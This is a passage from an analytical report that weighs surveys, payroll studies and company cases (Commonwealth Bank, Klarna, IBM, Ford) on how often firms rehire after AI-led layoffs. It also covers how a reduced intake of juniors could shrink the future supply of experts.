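Careerminds, which published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), helps dismissed workers find new jobs and sells workforce-planning software. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when employers hire, gives its main result in a press release, *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?* Orgvue, which published *New Research Exposes the Complexity of Deploying AI Systems in the Workforce* (2026), sells software for planning reorganizations. SHL, which sells employment tests, surveyed workers instead of managers, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*.

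| Survey | Who answered | Result | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles | Organizations that had made AI-led layoffs |
| Robert Half, 2026 | About 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% had rehired for the same or a similar role | Managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI |
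| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US managers in HR | 32% had to rehire | Organizations that had cut jobs because AI promised savings |
| SHL, June and July 2026 | More than 1,000 US workers | 19.1% had lost a job to AI and then received a request to return | Apparently everyone surveyed |

Careerminds' figure is the highest and the hardest to interpret. It combines the 32.7% of organizations that had rehired for a quarter to half of the roles with the 35.6% that had rehired for more than half. Careerminds also reports that most of them rehired within six months and only 2.1% waited more than a year. But it surveyed only people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so hardly any could have waited that long.

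Its headline on costs also wrongly states that 75% of organizations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved. In the figures below it, 30.9% spent more on bringing roles back than they had saved by cutting them, 42.4% broke even, and 26.7% came out ahead.

Reports of the Robert Half survey differ on both the percentage and the group it describes. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* states that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back, which sounds like a share of all employers. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* at one point also presents the 32% as a share of all employers. But the press release limits the figure to managers who had eliminated a role, as did Robert Half's operational president, Dawn Fay, when she spoke to the broadcaster WPXI. If a quarter of the 2,000 managers had cut a role because of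 AI, 32% of them would be 160 people, or only 8% of everyone surveyed.

TechSpot, citing a Fast Company article, gives 29% instead of 32%. Both figures probably come from the same survey, because TechSpot's numbers for finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%) match those in IBTimes UK. Robert Half itself publishes 32% in the release and in *Navigating the AI era*, so that seems the better figure.

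Managers sometimes rehire for reasons other than AI failing. In Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, 34% of those who had eliminated positions later restored them or added very similar ones, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. When asked why, with more than one answer allowed, 38% said AI had needed more human oversight than expected, and the same share said demand had grown and they needed more capacity. In addition, 37% said their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools, so those teams may never have stopped doing the work themselves.

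Orgvue's 32% matches Robert Half's but is based on fewer answers. Its release doesn't give the number of organizations that had cut jobs because of AI. In an earlier Orgvue survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, 39% had done so, and 55% of those called it the wrong decision. If the share was also 39% among the 300 HR managers, the 32% comes from 117 organizations. With a sample that small, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 24% and 40%.

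The SHL result is very unlikely to hold for the whole workforce. The US has roughly 160 million workers, so 19.1% would mean that about 30 million had lost a job to AI and then heard from their old employer about returning. By October 2026, US companies had announced 121,401 job cuts that year that they attributed to AI, according to UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement*, which cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Many cuts go unannounced, but probably not the 99% needed to explain the gap. Some respondents may have counted a changed role or a lost contract as replacement by AI.

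### Five per cent in the employment records

Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the workforce-analytics company Visier examined employment records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. About 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the company that had laid them off. That share had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen. Visier's Andrea Derler said it was hard to tell why.

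This figure covers layoffs for any reason and counts people, whereas the surveys of managers mostly count firms, so the two can differ widely and both be right. Suppose 100 firms each lay off 100 people, and 32 of the firms later refill 30 jobs each. If a little over half of those jobs go to people the firm had laid off, about 5.3% of all laid-off workers return.

Careerminds' answers are harder to reconcile with the records. If every organization had cut the same number of jobs, Careerminds' figures would imply that employers refilled at least 26% of them. To match Visier's 5.3%, only one in five of the refilled jobs could have gone to a former employee. That could happen if firms hired newcomers or workers in countries with lower wages. Firms may also reverse AI-related layoffs much more often than other layoffs, or the people who answered Careerminds' survey may have been unusual.

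How quickly a firm regains its execution capacity depends on who fills the job. In the earlier relearning example, former adjusters took eight weeks to return to normal output, while recruits took 40 weeks to reach it. When a firm refills a role with a newcomer, its headcount recovers well before its skill does.

Analysts' widely quoted predictions don't establish how common reversals are, because none of them is a count of people who have returned. Forrester, a research firm, predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI. According to IBTimes UK, Gartner, another research firm, expects that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire for similar work, often under new job titles. TechSpot describes that forecast as applying only to customer service. ITPro's *Replacing workers with AI?* reports a later Gartner forecast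 that firms will rehire about 30% of the employees they replaced with AI by 2029. Information Age's *AI layoffs could lead to hiring boom* adds that the later forecast drew on a survey of just under 300 heads of HR. Gartner's first figure is a share of companies and its second is a share of employees, so the lower number doesn't show that Gartner has become more cautious. Forrester's figure is a share of layoffs, so it isn't directly comparable with either.

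### Cuts that had little to do with AI

A firm that blames AI for a layoff may not have given the work to AI. In Orgvue's survey, 43% of organizations named economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% named restructuring, while 69% of HR leaders said their organizations used AI to justify a wider range of changes. A Resume.org survey, as summarized by the business association NJBIA, found that six in ten companies used AI as a scapegoat for layoffs. If a firm that didn't give the work to AI hires again when sales recover, it has reversed an ordinary layoff, and the rehiring is not evidence of how well people can take work back from an agent.

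Firms also cut jobs before they know whether the technology works. In a Gartner study, 80% of the organizations that had piloted AI or autonomous technology reported workforce reductions, whether or not the technology was producing returns, according to Fortune (2026). But in Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount because of AI, TechSpot reports. The 80% figure includes other kinds of automation, so it probably overstates how often AI leads to cuts.

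S&P Global, which surveys businesses about economic conditions, has less to gain from a dramatic result than a staffing firm does. It found that more private-sector firms reported job losses from AI over the previous year than reported gains, by a margin of five percentage points. On balance, AI seems to have reduced employment, but by much less than the layoff surveys suggest.

### What the companies themselves said

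Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service roles in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising and that managers were asking staff to work overtime. The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August. It said its assessment had not considered everything relevant and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant", according to IBTimes UK.

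The case is a good example of a firm misjudging what a bot can do. But the bank reversed its decision in less than two months, too soon for much skill to fade, and it still employed other people in the same service, so it had almost nothing to rebuild.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a more ambiguous case. Its headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400, according to Careerminds, and it advertised its chatbot as doing the work of hundreds of agents. The Associated Press reports that Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs.

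A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that the company had hired a small number of highly skilled agents for difficult and sensitive cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026), a report in Hindi. The aim was to learn where customers value a person most. This account is more modest than that of Careerminds, which describes Klarna as rehiring "those roles". People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire* notes that AI still answers routine questions. Klarna has added people to an automated service, so its experience can't show whether it could run customer service without the chatbot.

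IBM, which did not reverse a layoff in the same sense, uses an assistant called AskHR that resolves 94% of routine HR queries and leaves the other 6% to people. It also plans to triple entry-level hiring in the US in 2026. Its head of HR, Nickle LaMoreaux, told reporters that without new entry-level staff there would be no pipeline in three to five years. IBM thus plans to hire juniors partly because it expects to need experts later. Garicano and Rayo's model suggests that many firms won't find this worthwhile. IBM has only announced its plan so far, and tripling a small number could still leave few juniors.

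Ford hired, promoted or rehired 350 experienced engineers, whom it calls its "gray beards", over three years, according to IBTimes UK. Some reports give the impression that Ford hired them all in June 2026 after AI quality checks disappointed, but June was when Ford talked about them. Some were former employees, while others came from suppliers or already worked at Ford. None of these reports shows that Ford had dismissed any of them because of AI.

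Ford's engineers mentor younger colleagues and solve quality problems that automated systems had missed. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. In June, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's study of initial quality, its best result in 16 years. Ford credits both AI and the engineers, so the ranking doesn't show how much either contributed. Ford took three years to assemble this group even though it could promote its own staff and recruit from its suppliers, which is perhaps more useful for other firms to know than the ranking.

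These cases may understate how common reversals are, because companies have reasons to keep a reversal quiet. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told the Associated Press that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, which makes undoing them embarrassing. The vendors' surveys, however, may exaggerate the number of reversals.

### Why quick rehiring is limited evidence

If firms can refill many jobs within six months, they can probably recover some capacity just as quickly while their former staff are available. Colacurcio (2026), chief executive of the software company Syndio, describes one such case in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*. Syndio let a labour economist go in May 2026 and rehired him in August. He had worked there for five years, so he presumably needed little retraining after three months away.

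But the same reorganization gave some Syndio employees larger jobs and sales targets, and several of them, whom the company had meant to keep, resigned within a few months. A firm that plans to keep a small reserve of practised staff faces the same risk, since they may not like what is left of their jobs.

Former staff may also want more money to come back. In the SHL survey, only 6.6% of US workers said they would not return under any circumstances, but about half would want a significant pay rise. Around 40% wanted a written guarantee of job security, and a similar share wanted openness about how AI would affect their role. The question was hypothetical, and people who need a job may accept less.

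Even so, higher pay could cancel out much of the benefit of rehiring. In the hypothetical claims department, bringing back 67 former adjusters instead of training 67 recruits saved about $2.3 million in lost work. If the former adjusters cost 20% more than their old rate of $60 an hour, and recruits would accept the old rate, rehiring adds $1.6 million a year. That would use up the saving in less than a year and a half, although the department would still have served its customers much sooner.

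Availability declines too. Suppose the department dismissed 142 of its 150 people and that each month 5% of those still available retire, move away or settle into a job they won't leave. This rate is invented, but some such decline is almost certain:

| Time since the cuts | Former adjusters still available |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 104 |
| 12 months | 77 |
| 24 months | 41 |
| 5 years | 7 |

The department kept eight people and needs 67 more. For a little over a year after the layoff, it could fill all of those jobs with former adjusters. Surveys conducted within 12 months of a layoff cover only this easier period, so they are poor evidence of how a return would go after five years.

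Selection bias makes the problem worse. The firms that rehired quickly were mostly those that soon saw their AI fall short, or that had cut too many people for other reasons. A firm whose agents handle claims well for five years has no reason to rehire, so it doesn't appear among the reversals. Yet its staff have gone longest without doing the work themselves, and it has the fewest former employees to call back. At the accounting firm AccComp, skills faded unnoticed because the software was reliable. The surveys therefore describe firms where human capacity was relatively easy to rebuild.

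The four surveys also count hiring, and none measured whether a department settled as many cases as before, or as accurately, once it had rehired. In the Careerminds survey, which comes closest to covering capability, 32.9% of respondents said their organizations had lost critical skills and expertise with the people they laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. These are managers' impressions less than a year after the cuts, but they suggest that managers can notice a loss of capacity well before anyone's skills have had time to decay.

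### Juniors whom firms never hired

Payroll data are more informative than rehiring surveys about the training pipeline, because a firm can rehire workers it dismissed but not beginners it never trained.

In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

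Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. According to UA.News, this compares young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations with what it would have been if it had grown as fast as that of less exposed workers of the same age. Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell. If employment in less exposed jobs rose from 100 to 125, employment in exposed jobs could have risen from 100 to 101 and still be 19% behind. The update evidently doesn't present the gap as a sign of general job losses, since its title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

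In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than more departures. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as having expanded too quickly beforehand.

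If firms mainly stop hiring juniors, the loss won't appear in layoff announcements or in surveys about rehiring. Nobody has a redundancy to regret.

Employers' stated plans mostly fit the payroll data. Robert Half found that 35% of hiring managers were placing more emphasis on experienced than on entry-level candidates. Nearly a third of HR professionals surveyed by Careerminds said AI layoffs had affected entry-level roles most, about twice the share who named mid-level staff. Forrester expects many firms that reverse cuts to hire cheaper workers abroad, so beginners at home may not get these jobs back even if people do the work again. An insurer that hired abroad could still rebuild its capacity, but it would be training beginners there instead.

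### Remote work and graduate unemployment

Remote work could explain part of the pattern. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and beginners seem to learn less when experienced colleagues aren't nearby (Emanuel and colleagues, cited in Ide). Employers who find remote beginners expensive to train might hire fewer of them even if AI couldn't do the work.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues checked this in 2025 by leaving out occupations that people can easily do remotely, and still found a gap, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But it may explain more of the gap in some occupations than in others, and many insurers let claims handlers work from home.

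What a firm should do depends on why firms are hiring fewer beginners. If agents now do the simple work, giving that work back to people would give beginners something to do again. If the reason is that beginners aren't trained well remotely, a firm could give up its agents and still produce few experts, unless it also brought beginners and veterans together.

Wu's finding that graduate unemployment has not spiked and the payroll studies can both be right. If one graduate in ten would normally start in a highly exposed job, and 19% of those jobs disappear, 1.9% of graduates are affected. If half of them find other work, graduate unemployment rises by about one percentage point, which is easy to miss among the usual year-to-year changes.

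Low graduate unemployment is only partly reassuring about the supply of experts. It suggests that an insurer planning to return to human claims handling could find educated recruits, though it might have to attract them from other jobs. Those recruits may not know how to handle a claim, since a graduate who becomes a teacher instead of an adjuster is employed but doesn't gain experience with claims.

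### The supply of experts in five to ten years

The effect of a smaller intake on the number of experts is slow. Suppose an industry has 10,000 expert adjusters, 6% of whom leave each year, and has always trained just enough beginners to replace them. Beginners need five years to become experts. If the intake now falls, those already in training keep the number steady for five years, and the decline begins after that:

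| Fall in the intake of beginners | Experts after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,900 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 8,700 | 7,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 7,300 | 4,000 |

A 19% fall in intake, the same size as the gap in the payroll data, would therefore reduce the number of experts by only about 5% in ten years. That is a much smaller loss than some commentary on entry-level jobs suggests. But the 19% is an average over many occupations and firms, and firms that have handed whole processes to agents may have cut their intake by far more. The calculation also assumes that insurers keep employing their claims experts. If they dismiss most of them, the number falls immediately, however many beginners there are.

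Payroll records also don't show what beginners learn. The pipeline would look healthy even if trainees only approved agents' summaries all day.

Many executives believe that juniors are already learning less. In a 2026 study of 70 senior leaders by the consultancy BCG, half said skills were already eroding in their organizations, and 53% (37 people) named slower development of junior talent as one of the signs. More than 60% expected the loss of skills to become a material threat within three to five years. But the sample was small, BCG advises companies on such problems, and nobody tested the juniors. The leaders may also be repeating a worry they have read about.

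Despite their concern, only about one in ten of the companies had an organization-wide strategy or targeted measures against the loss of skills, and a third had not explicitly discussed it.

An insurer could get better evidence from its own records by counting how many trainees each year become able to decide a difficult claim without an AI agent's help. If that number fell over several years, the insurer could foresee a shortage of experts well before it began to lose them.
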